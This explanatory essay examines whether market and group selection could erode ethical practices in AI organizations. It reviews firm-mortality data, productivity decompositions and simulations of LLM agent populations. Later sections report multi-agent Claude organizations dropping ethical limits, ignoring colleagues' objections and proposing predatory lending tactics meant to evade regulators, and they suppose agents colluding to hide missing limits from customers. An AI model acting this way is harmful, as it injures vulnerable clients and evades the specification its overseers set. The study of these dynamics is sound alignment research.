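If firms hardly change, their population can change only as fast as firms appear, grow and disappear. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, examined 26,561 companies that traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in their database and as dead when it stopped. Thousands were still alive in 2009. Excluding them gives an estimated half-life of 7 years, which is too short because it leaves out many of the longest-lived companies. Three methods that include them give estimates between 10.5 and 12 years.

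A company's risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age, so one that had been listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the following year as one listed for ten. This fits badly with a simple version of Hannan and Freeman's account, in which companies fall further behind a changing world as they age and their risk should therefore rise.

But most of these deaths were not failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of them, bankruptcy and liquidation for 8%, and "other" causes for 28%. Daepp and colleagues note that an acquired company often lives on in some form inside its buyer. Its routines may therefore survive or even spread.

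A half-life of 10.5 years means that about 6.6% of companies disappear each year. Suppose half of all companies have a practice that fully protects them from disappearing for any reason, and that new companies copy existing ones at random. The practice would spread from 50% to 90% of companies in about 33 years. If it protected them only against bankruptcy and liquidation, which remove about 0.5% of companies a year, the same spread would take about four centuries. No real practice protects a company completely, so selection through disappearance alone would take longer than these figures. Differences in growth could speed it up.

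Listed companies have already survived an earlier, harsher stage of selection. About half of new firms die within five years, according to earlier research reviewed in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015). *On the Mortality of Companies* reports that American start-ups from 1947–1954 died off faster than those founded since 1994. By that measure, competition among human firms has not been speeding up.

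AI firms are easier to found, so they could come and go faster. If 6.6% of firms disappeared every month instead of every year, the 33 years would shrink to less than three. Mergers could also eliminate a firm's practices faster. A human buyer may take years to impose its routines on a company it has bought, and often fails, but an AI buyer could overwrite the acquired firm's templates on the first day, eliminating the old practices as completely as a bankruptcy would.

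### Change within firms and shifts between them

Mortality sets a speed limit, but says nothing about which firms gain ground. Economists have tried to find out by splitting the growth of an industry's productivity into change inside firms and shifts of business from one firm to another. Let $s_i$ be firm $i$'s share of the industry and $p_i$ its productivity, and let a bar stand for the average of the starting and final values. For firms that exist throughout the period, the change in the industry's productivity $P$ is

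$$\Delta P = \sum_i \bar s_i\,\Delta p_i + \sum_i \bar p_i\,\Delta s_i.$$

The *within* part comes first and the *between* part second. They correspond loosely to the transmission and selection terms of the Price equation.

Suppose firm A raises its productivity from 100 to 110 while its share grows from 50% to 60%, and firm B stays at 80. The industry average rises from 90 to 98. The formula assigns 5.5 of those 8 points to improvement within A and 2.5 to the shift from B to A. Another common method uses starting values instead of averages. It assigns 5 points to improvement and 2 to the shift, and leaves 1 point that belongs to both, because A improved and grew at the same time. Whether that point counts as selection is a matter of convention, and in real data this shared part can be a large fraction of the total.

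Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, tried both methods on American manufacturing plants. The plants' productivity, measured as output relative to a weighted mix of labor, capital and materials, grew by about 10% between 1977 and 1987. Dosi and colleagues later applied the formula above to output per worker in 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees. Their figures are for the median industry in each country.

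| Data | Within | Between survivors | Both at once | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plants, 1977–87, starting values | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| US plants, 1977–87, average values | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| French firms, 2000–07 | 90% | 10% | – | not measured |
| US firms, 2000–07 | 91% | 9% | – | not measured |
| UK firms, 2000–07 | 94% | 6% | – | not measured |
| German firms, 2001–07 | 101% | −1% | – | not measured |

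So most of the improvement happened inside plants and firms that stayed in business. This counts against a strong version of Hannan and Freeman's claim, at least for productivity. Even in the steel industry, where small mills replaced large integrated ones in a drastic restructuring, Foster and colleagues attribute 93% of the growth in output per hour to change within continuing plants (using starting values). Many of these plants shrank and retooled. The figure doesn't show how much of the change came from new equipment, new routines or a different workforce.

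Entry and exit mattered more over longer periods. Plants that closed within a year had provided only 2% of employment, but those that closed within ten years had provided 28%. Plants that opened during the decade were more productive than the ones they replaced, though still slightly less productive than the survivors. The data track plants, not companies, so a company that shuts an old mill and builds a new one counts as one exit and one entry. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to Chile and Korea and found that entry and exit contribute a larger share when the economy is growing fast. If AI makes an economy grow much faster, entry and exit may matter more than they did in American manufacturing.

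Firms differ greatly in productivity, so a lack of variation for selection to act on does not explain the small between part. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average produces more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it. Dosi and colleagues tested whether more productive firms grow faster. Productivity accounted for only 14% to 19% of the variation in sales growth, depending on the country, and they think this is probably an overestimate because unmeasured factors tend to raise both productivity and growth. Selection was no stronger in the freer markets of Britain and America than in France and Germany.

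Nearly all of that modest effect came from changes in productivity. A firm that became 1% more productive typically sold about 0.2% more that year, but the same gain lowered the following year's growth by about as much. If a firm became 10% more productive and stayed that way, these effects would cancel after the first year, so it would get a single boost of about 2% and then grow like everyone else. In the worked example, terse firms outgrew careful ones by 10% every year. If leaving out ethical limits only made a firm 10% more productive, and its sales responded as these manufacturers' sales did, terse firms would go from 50% of the population to about 50.5% and stay there.

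*Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi, 2010) reports that efficient firms in French and Italian industry earned persistently higher profits, but neither efficiency nor profit did much to predict growth. Nelson and Winter's mechanism requires profitable firms to reinvest and expand, and many apparently didn't. Owners may have taken the profits out. Growth is also hard to manage, since a firm has to find, train and supervise new people. An AI firm that can copy its workers would avoid much of this difficulty, so it could turn an advantage into growth more easily than those industrial firms could.

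None of this shows that selection among firms is weak in general, because productivity measures performance, not organizational fitness. Firms' growth rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20% a year in France and 40% in Britain. Lasting differences between firms other than productivity explained more of that variation than productivity did. Some of those differences may be in practices, such as how a firm raises money, that help it expand without making it better at its work.

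Market concentration would probably weaken selection. Dosi and colleagues found that selection acted more strongly on small and medium-sized firms than on large ones, and with only a few competitors, luck would outweigh small differences between them. A few giant AI firms might therefore largely resist selection by the market. Economists would record any selection among these firms' internal templates as change within firms.

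### What offshoots take with them

Selection also requires inheritance, and law firms offer some of the best evidence for it. *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips, 2005) traces Silicon Valley law firms back to the firms their founders had left. Founders were more likely to promote women in their new firms if their old firms had long had women partners, and less likely if their old firms had kept women in junior positions. The resemblance between old and new firms was stronger when they organized their work in the same way, which suggests that founders passed on part of it through routines.

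Some of these routines had effects that their founders may not have intended. A firm may offer generous parental leave and then, when choosing partners, pass over the women who take it. A founder who copies the leave policy because it seems progressive may unknowingly reproduce the old firm's record on promoting women. A well-meaning agent could likewise adopt a terse template without realizing its effects.

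Phillips did not observe individual routines moving between firms. Founders who had worked alongside women partners may instead have come to believe that women make good leaders. The effect was stronger for founders who had been junior employees, but this fits both explanations, since junior lawyers absorb both habits and opinions from their firms. Beliefs could also spread this way among fixed-value agents. Their goals can't change, but an agent that moved to a new firm with its memory intact could bring along a mistaken belief about what works.

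The offshoots' survival also depended on their ancestry. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational LifeChances* (Phillips 2002), which covers the same population from 1946 to 1996, reports that what founders brought from a parent firm generally helped the new firm survive. Firms whose parents were failing did worse, as did those with several parents, perhaps because their founders had to reconcile incompatible ways of working. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (Klepper 2007) describes a similar pattern in the early American car industry. Leading carmakers produced more spin-offs, and their spin-offs outlasted other newcomers. Fitness was partly inherited, as Lewontin's third principle requires.

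However, a partner who leaves a human firm to found a new one spreads the old firm's successful practices but also weakens it by taking clients, contacts and know-how. Phillips found that the parent firm became more likely to fail afterwards, and that the effect depended on how senior the founder had been. An AI firm that opens a branch loses neither files nor staff, so it would largely avoid this harm.

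### Competition between human groups

Laws stop firms from destroying one another by force. For most of history, societies had no such protection, and some anthropologists think competition between them shaped human customs. According to their theory of *cultural group selection*, customs that helped groups cooperate spread because those groups outlasted or absorbed others. Darwin had suggested something similar.

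The theory avoids a familiar objection to genetic group selection, that migration soon makes neighboring groups genetically alike. Newcomers to a human group usually learn its customs. Punishment, reputation and the habit of doing what most people do can also keep neighboring groups' customs different, even when people move between them. AI firms would be an extreme case, because a copy that moves to another firm can start on the new templates immediately and bring nothing with it. Differences between firms could therefore last however often they exchanged members.

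Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, tested whether cultural group selection was fast enough to matter. From early ethnographers' reports of warfare in New Guinea, they estimated that as many as about 30% of local groups disappeared per generation in some areas, and fewer in others. Members of a defeated group usually took refuge with friends and relatives elsewhere, so many of them survived. They concluded that a helpful custom would need roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread from one group to most of the others.

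A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose 10% of the groups without a custom disappear in each 25-year generation, groups with it never do, and randomly chosen survivors split to replace the lost groups. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ per generation. For the custom to spread from 10% to 90% of groups, that ratio must grow by a factor of 81, which takes about 42 generations, or a little over a thousand years. If 20% disappear, it takes about 20 generations, or five hundred years.

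This makes cultural group selection a poor explanation for anything that changes within a few lifetimes, as Soltis and colleagues acknowledged. Supporters reply that customs can also spread without any group going extinct, when a group attracts migrants or imitators. But imitation makes the process harder to distinguish from individuals choosing better customs for themselves.

Other critics reject the comparison with natural selection altogether. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that societies do not copy themselves as genes do. He argued that people invent their institutions on purpose, and that a society usually counts as successful because it grew larger or more powerful, not because it left many copies. In his view, calling this selection adds little to historians' existing accounts of conquest.

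Pinker's objection about copying is much weaker for AI organizations, but his one about design still applies, because agents would write and edit their templates deliberately.

The slow pace estimated from New Guinea may not apply to AI firms. The calculation depends on the number of rounds in which groups disappear, and a round lasted a generation only because human groups take that long to grow and split. If 10% of the AI firms without a certain practice disappeared each month, and firms with it survived and opened branches to replace them, the 42 rounds would take three and a half years.

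## Simulations of selection among groups of AI agents

In a simulation, an experimenter can keep the members of each group unchanged and run the contest for thousands of generations, which isn't possible when studying the record of human firms. But the experimenter has to decide in advance what the agents compete over, what they copy and how groups form, and those decisions can determine the result.

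### Strategies that agents hand down

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve copies of one language model play a donation game. Each copy started with 10 units. In every round, half of the copies decided how much to give to a partner, who received double the amount. No two copies met twice, so a donor could benefit from a gift only through its reputation. Donors saw what their partner last gave and a little of what earlier partners gave. After twelve rounds, the six copies with the most units went on to the next generation, and six new copies read those six copies' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

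Every copy has the same weights and the same instruction to end up with as many units as possible. Only the strategy, a single sentence, passes from one generation to the next. The setup is therefore fairly close to a population of fixed-value agents, although the strategies belong to individuals and there is only one group.

The outcome depended on the model. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three of five runs, while copies of GPT-4o grew slightly poorer in all five. Small differences at the start may have mattered a great deal. The first generation of Claude agents gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation depends on initial giving being above some threshold, but five runs are too few to locate it.

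They also couldn't tell how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. Some of the rise in generosity may therefore belong to the Price equation's transmission term, because the model may make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer one hard arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each problem. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) it writes.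 When an agent goes bankrupt, the same model creates a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model learns the payment rule.

Accuracy began at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the first, where mistakes were expensive, and fell to 10% in the second, where writing was expensive. At the start of the second market, an average agent wrote 309 tokens per answer, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents whose prompts told them to work silently lasted longer, and in eight runs out of ten the whole final population descended from a single founder. The market put no price on accuracy, but accuracy fell as answers got shorter because a model that writes less does less of the calculation.

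In the control, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but it suggests that rewriting alone tends to make prompts more thorough. Selection for cheapness was strong enough to overcome that tendency. In the market that punished mistakes, rewriting may account for part of the improvement, but probably less than half, because agents there were replaced less than half as often as in the control.

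The cheap prompts spread because they save money, as the terse firms do in the worked example. They mostly tell the agent how to work, so they may well leave its goals unchanged. But each agent works alone, and the market pays full price even for wrong answers, which few real customers would do for long.

### Hundreds of users who copy what pays

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents play three games that set individual gain against the common good. Each game lasts 20 rounds. The players are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

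- In the public goods game, each player keeps a unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the players contribute. Players who don't contribute also keep their own unit.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest. Each can take a modest share or twice as much, and heavy harvesting can destroy the stock permanently.

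Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies for each game. Half of the instructions were Collective, asking for a strategy that was, for example, "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half were Selfish. The same model then turned each strategy into a short program. The programs can react to what other players do, but nobody edits them afterwards.

The evolving population consists of 512 simulated users, each with a setup made up of one model and one instruction. In every generation the users' programs play four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then looks at one other user, chosen at random, and copies that user's setup with probability

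$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}},$$

where $\pi$ is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, which is 1 in the main experiment, controls how much payoffs matter. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. If the other user is ahead by 0.1, the probability is only 52.5%. Such a small bias still adds up. A setup that always kept that lead would go from 10% to 90% of users in about 90 generations, and the simulation runs for 2,000. Each part of a setup also has a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random.

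Willis and colleagues ran each case 100 times and averaged the last 100 generations. Welfare here is the players' combined payoff, scaled between the lowest and highest totals the game allows.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
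| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The large groups' score of 23% in the collective risk game is no better than the score of about 24% that a group of 64 would get if nobody contributed. Scores can fall below that level because the lowest possible total occurs when contributions fall just short of the target, so that players contribute and get nothing in return.

The language models stay the same throughout, while the users' choices of model and instruction evolve. If the users count as the members, their goal of a higher payoff stays fixed and their setups are their practices. The result then looks like collective drift, since no user wanted welfare of 4%. If the AI assistants are the members instead, agents told to be selfish have replaced agents told to serve the group, and fixed values do not prevent this change in the mix of goals.

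The share of Selfish instructions also poorly predicts how agents behave. When the researchers raised $\beta$ to 4, making users much more sensitive to payoffs, the share of Collective users in the common pool game with groups of four fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose slightly, to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini with a Selfish instruction, and Gemini's selfish programs conserve the stock quite well in small groups.

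### Why the small groups did better

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably helped the small groups. If half of all users are Collective, a Collective user in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance of being with three other Collective users. Such a group may do so well that its members get copied, even if Collective users in mixed groups lose out. In a group of 64, the chance that the other 63 are all Collective is about one in nine quintillion.

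One of their checks counts against this explanation. They point out that playing more games per generation averages out the lucky groupings that group selection acts on. But when they raised the number of games from four to sixteen, welfare in the small groups barely changed, going from 65% to 63% in the public goods game and from 91% to 90% in the common pool game.

Group size also changes the incentives. In the public goods game the multiplier is always 2, so a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.50 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. A contributor therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group, whatever the other players do. Testing group size on its own would require raising the multiplier to 32 in the groups of 64, which would bring the return back to 0.50.

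How players react to a defector probably matters as well. Gemini's typical Collective strategy in the public goods game is close to cooperating only if all three other players did so in the last round. A user who turns selfish soon loses the contributions of partners like that. In a group of 64, one defector changes the count the others see by only one in 63, and few programs will respond.

Selection seems to favor cooperation much more in two-player games, where each player has the most control over its partner. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four recent models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Twelve agents, four of each attitude, then competed until one attitude took over. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt,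 and the neutral attitude did in the other two. Aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, because their opponents retaliated. With the simplest prompt, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies scored about 1.1 points a round against cooperative ones, which scored 3.0 with each other.

This protection weakens when players make mistakes. When a tenth of all moves were flipped at random and eight of the twelve starting agents were aggressive, the aggressive attitude took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why his results are more encouraging than those of Willis and colleagues, since the two studies also use different copying rules. The agents' ability to respond to a particular partner seems likely to be part of the reason.

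*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) also reports that selection consistently favored cooperation in a simulated society of language-model agents. However, its agents hold different moralities, and the paper studies which kind survives, so its results are evidence more about competition between values than about practices.

### Boundaries between groups

The groups in Willis and colleagues' simulation break up after every game, so they can't develop practices of their own. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models groups that last. Their members are people, and the model follows the spread of two ways of using AI. *Complement* users ask an AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while *Substitute* users let the AI produce most of it.

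In the model, everyone learns a skill from the most skilled person in their group. Learners usually fall short of that person by an error $\alpha$, but their results vary by an amount $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ above), and a few surpass their teacher. The next generation then learns from the best of them. In a population of $N$ people who all use AI in the same way, average skill grows in proportion to

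$$-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5 without AI, and that there are 1,000 people. In one of the cases that Zhong and colleagues examine, Complement use cuts the error by 20% and the variation by 5%, while Substitute use cuts both by half. The expression gives 2.76 for Complement and 1.37 for Substitute, so a population of Complement users improves about twice as fast. But among people learning from the same teacher, Substitute users do better, falling short of the teacher by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.53 for Complement users. Substitute use therefore outcompetes Complement use when everyone can copy everyone else, and the population improves more slowly as a result.

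Boundaries between groups can reverse this. The researchers divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One began without AI, one had a few Complement users and one had a few Substitute users. People copied the AI habits of more skilled people, whom they met mostly within their own group. Across 100 runs, Complement use spread through the population only if more than about 90% of these encounters were reserved for the person's own group. The boundary gave the Complement group time to pull ahead before Substitute use could spread into it. The threshold is approximate, since Complement use also became dominant in a single run at 85% with somewhat different assumptions about AI.

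Everyone in this model always wants to become more skilled, so only their practices change. The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI reduces variation. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support and that AI might speed up learning enough to make up for the loss.

Templates are so easy to copy that more than a tenth of what AI firms learn could come from outside. If the mechanism is real, trade secrecy would then help by giving firms whose practices take time to work a chance to show their benefits. But it would also keep a repaired template from reaching firms that still use the faulty one. A boundary also helps only if the better practice eventually makes the group more successful, which an ethical limit that protects outsiders may never do.

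Competition between groups can also affect how agents treat members of their own group. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that agents cooperated more when they both met repeatedly within their group and competed with other groups than when only one of these conditions held. Cooperation within a group can harm outsiders, though; for example, a firm's agents could work together to hide a missing limit from a customer.

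### Groups that change while individual scores stay flat

Selection can change how groups behave even if nobody selects groups. Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, evolved simple simulated vehicles that follow a chemical trail, somewhat as ants do. A neural network with 82 weights steers each vehicle. The researchers scored each network by how much of the chemical one vehicle collected alone. Every ten generations, they released 1,024 copies of the best network together. The copies laid their own trails, so each one responded to the others.

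In the run that Takata and colleagues describe most fully, the single vehicle had nearly stopped improving by generation 500. The crowd performed best at about that point and then got worse, although a vehicle on its own still scored as well as before. Across ten runs, crowd performance varied widely once the individual vehicles were good. They suggest that the weights kept changing at random in ways that affected a crowd but not a vehicle on its own. Ten runs with such varied outcomes only weakly support the stronger claim in their abstract, that over-optimizing individuals almost always makes groups less effective.

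These vehicles are not fixed-value agents, because their weights change in every generation. But a firm's templates could behave the same way. Suppose a firm tests each new template on one agent and keeps any version that scores as well as the old one. Two versions could score equally on that test but produce very different results when a thousand agents all use the same version together. Random drift would then determine how the firm behaves as a whole.

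### Selecting whole groups

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulates a group with a practice of its own. Language-model agents propose norms in plain language and vote on them. The simulator repeats the winning norm to every agent in the next round, and the agents use it to decide how to act and whom to punish. The norm is much like a line in a firm's template. Since the members choose it, a change of norm is collective drift only if it has effects they did not foresee.

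The main simulations differ in what spreads, what stays the same and which modeling choice does most to produce the result.

| Simulation | What spreads | What stays the same | Choice that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | One-sentence strategies | The model and its instruction to maximize its own units | Which model writes and rewrites the strategies |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | The model | What the market charges for |
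| Willis and colleagues | Users' choice of model and instruction | Each model, and the users' wish for higher payoffs | Group size, with a multiplier that doesn't grow with it |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes | The model within each run | Repeated play between two agents |
| Zhong and colleagues | People's ways of using AI | The wish to become more skilled | The assumed loss of variation, and how much people learn from outsiders |
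| Takata and colleagues | Neural network weights | The task and the scoring rule | Scoring each agent alone |

Successful groups do not found new groups in any of these six simulations. Doulcier and colleagues did simulate communities of microbes that produced offspring communities, but the microbes themselves evolved. A direct test of selection among organizations of fixed-value agents would need both groups that reproduce and members that never change.

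For such a test, researchers could staff a few hundred simulated firms with copies of one model and give each firm its own template. Firms that won customers would open branches, which would inherit the parent's template with an occasional edit. In a second population, firms would open branches at random, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' control, to show how much of the change came from the edits alone. In a third, the agents could read the whole template and repair it. Comparing the first population with the third would show whether agents who still care about a limit can restore it as fast as competition removes it.

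## Experiments comparing AI organizations with single agents

Selection can change how organizations behave only if organizing copies of a model changes what they do. The simplest test is to give the same job to a single copy and to a group of copies. Any consistent difference then comes from the prompts, the division of work or the messages the copies exchange. The cause of the difference matters as much as its size, because unchanged weights are only a rough stand-in for fixed values.

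### The same job, done alone and in a group

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, compared AI organizations with single agents on twelve tasks. In ten of them, a client asks a simulated consultancy for a business proposal. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web search intern email one another until a communication director writes the proposal.

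Each request resembles a case in which a US federal agency acted against wrongdoing. In one request, a regional bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. In its data, poorer borrowers and some minorities bring in the most revenue, because they refinance, extend their loans and pay late fees. The lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million in 2011 to settle claims that it had discriminated against such borrowers.

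The other two tasks are for a software team. A project manager splits the job into tickets, and coding agents complete them and approve each other's work. One task is to write the news recommendation program described earlier. The other is to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers designed each task so that no program could fully meet both the business goal and the ethical one.

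They also tried to make the comparison fair to the single copy. In the consultancy tasks, it was given a list of the roles and told to act out a discussion among them before writing. In the software tasks, it was allowed more iterations.

Every result has a business score and an ethics score, each from 0 to 1. Language models grade the proposals, using a rubric from consulting competitions for business and Anthropic's published constitution for ethics. The constitution sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, so this ethics score measures only adherence to the developer's specification. The software scores come from running the programs, with ethics scores based on how much misinformation the programs recommend or how many sepsis cases they miss.

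### Higher business scores and lower adherence

With Claude Opus 4.1, consultancy organizations scored 0.550 higher on business and 0.483 lower on ethics than single copies of the model. In the software tasks, organizations also scored higher on business and lower on ethics, but by smaller margins.

The lending task produced one of the widest gaps between single copies and organizations. Shen and colleagues report that single copies averaged 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while organizations averaged 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. In one run, a single copy refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. An organization proposed to look for customers in zip codes where households earn less than $45,000, sell them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keep documentation to defend the bank against regulators.

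Single copies refuse more often than organizations do, and a refusal usually earns the top ethics score. To measure how much of the ethics gap this explains, the researchers removed all the refusals and compared the remaining proposals. On the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, the single copies' lead fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, so refusals account for about 22% of the gap. In a task about increasing painkiller sales, for example, single copies that wrote a proposal scored 5.16 on ethics and organizations scored 3.42.

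The gap also appears when humans grade the proposals. Paid raters judged 74 of them without knowing which system had written each one. They were told to consider what would happen if a company carried the proposal out, however politely it was worded. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, their scores averaged 0.38 for organizations and 0.72 for single copies. The language models' averages for the same proposals were 0.42 and 0.85. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how much the raters would have disagreed.

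The grading itself creates part of the trade-off in the consultancy tasks. The business rubric marks down a proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, so a copy that declines the client's plan loses business points by definition. The software tasks don't have this flaw, but it can be unclear whether a program misses sepsis cases because the team chose to save money or because it coordinated badly and wrote a poor program.

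All twelve tasks also deliberately put profit and ethics in conflict, so they can show that organizing copies may lower adherence, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

### How limits and objections get lost

Shen and colleagues identify two main causes from the transcripts. The first is the division of work. When a manager splits a job, any limit it doesn't write into a sub-task tends to get lost. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents assigned to financial projections or web searches just did their tasks. In the worked example, the terse firms were assumed to leave out limits, but here nobody planned the omission.

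Dividing the work also changed the kind of program the software teams wrote. In 30 of 50 runs of the news task, a single copy combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, whereas an organization relied on a language model with no explicit safeguards in 37 of 50 runs. But the organizations explored a wider range of solutions, including some that scored high on ethics and moderately well on business, and a client might well prefer those.

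The second cause is that objections do not reach the final result. When some consultancy agents raised ethical concerns by email, others who were busy with their own sub-tasks often ignored the concerns and later stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. If some agents refused to take part, the others carried on, so the agent that wrote the proposal saw mostly the work of agents who hadn't objected. A single agent that objects can't be left out in this way.

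Other agents noticed the problem, but instead of rejecting a harmful strategy, they added caveats or a plan for documenting compliance and kept the strategy in the proposal. Shen and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful extend that helpfulness to requests from other agents.

The first cause applies directly to fixed-value agents, since it requires no change in goals. It is less clear whether the second does, because an agent that receives an objection and ignores it knows about the concern. Its narrow role may have led it to assume that another agent would deal with the matter, or the role prompt may have changed its goals. The single copies saw the whole request and usually considered the ethical problem, which fits the view that much of the loss comes from how organizations distribute information and authority.

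Shen and colleagues state that simple forms of review did not close the gap in their mitigation experiments, but they report no figures.

### Results that depend on the model

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that its developer had specifically tested for safety as an agent. The table gives the organizations' average score minus the single copies' average score.

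| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |

In consultancy, the ethics gap between organizations and single agents nearly closed with the new model. Single copies of the new model scored only about 0.07 higher on ethics than single copies of the old one, but organizations scored about 0.50 higher. The new model therefore improved mainly in how it behaves inside a group. Organizations still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores in two scenarios, one about a car plant and one about influencing voters.

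The ethics gap in the sepsis task also nearly closed, to 0.007. However, most organizations of Opus 4.5 used methods that Shen and colleagues associate with ethics scores between 0.80 and 0.97, while single copies clustered around 1.0, which suggests a somewhat larger average gap.

In news recommendation, by contrast, single copies and organizations both improved by 0.213 on ethics, so the gap between them stayed the same. An organization of the new model scored about 0.07 higher than a single copy of the old model, but still lower than a single copy of the new one. Someone who cares about the total amount of misinformation might count this as a success, but the organizations still failed to keep to their members' standards.

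Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but two models from OpenAI showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, which left its organizations less room to do worse. OpenAI may never have trained it to follow Anthropic's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded it against OpenAI's published specification, and found differences in only some scenarios. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails or format them correctly, and its single copies frequently beat its organizations even on business. Because its agents couldn't exchange messages reliably, its results are poor evidence about the effects of organizing.

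*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* reported the pattern across all settings in an earlier version. The evidence has since narrowed, and the paper now claims only that in some realistic cases a single agent keeps to its specification and an organization of the same model does not. The Opus 4.5 results support this narrower claim and count against the view that the gap is inevitable.

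### What selection could work on

If clients hired the AI consultancy with the higher business score, consultancies that divided their work among copies of Opus 4.1 would win more contracts than those that used a single copy. Selection could then favor dividing work among copies, which would also bring lower ethics scores.

The Price equation gives a rough idea of how much the change of model matters. If equal numbers of firms use single copies and organizations, and a firm's growth rises in proportion to its business score, the effect of selection on the average ethics score is roughly proportional to the business gap times the ethics gap. For consultancy, this product is $0.550 \times 0.483 \approx 0.27$ with Opus 4.1 and $0.062 \times 0.045 \approx 0.003$ with Opus 4.5, about a hundredth as much, because both gaps shrank. For news recommendation, it rose slightly, from about 0.012 to 0.014.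 Real clients may not reward these scores, and human firms' growth responds only weakly to productivity.

Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies at random to see how an organization's design affects its scores. The consultancies had between 3 and 16 agents and varied in their mix of specialists and generalists, in who could email whom, and in structure (hierarchical, flat, random or arranged around a central hub). These differences had little effect on the scores, although hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both.

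The agents' prompts mattered more. Some agents had benign prompts, and others had prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics. A larger share of agents with benign prompts raised an organization's ethics score and lowered its business score. In the organizations with the best combinations of the two scores, all the agents had the same kind of prompt. Adding a few agents with the harmful prompts to a benign organization lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain in its business score.

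Because branches inherit their parent's prompts, selection for business results would tend to favor prompts that encourage agents to ignore ethics. But such prompts may also change the agents' goals, which makes this result hard to use as evidence about agents with fixed values. Organization charts can vary without changing the agents' goals, but in this experiment they produced very little variation for selection to act on.

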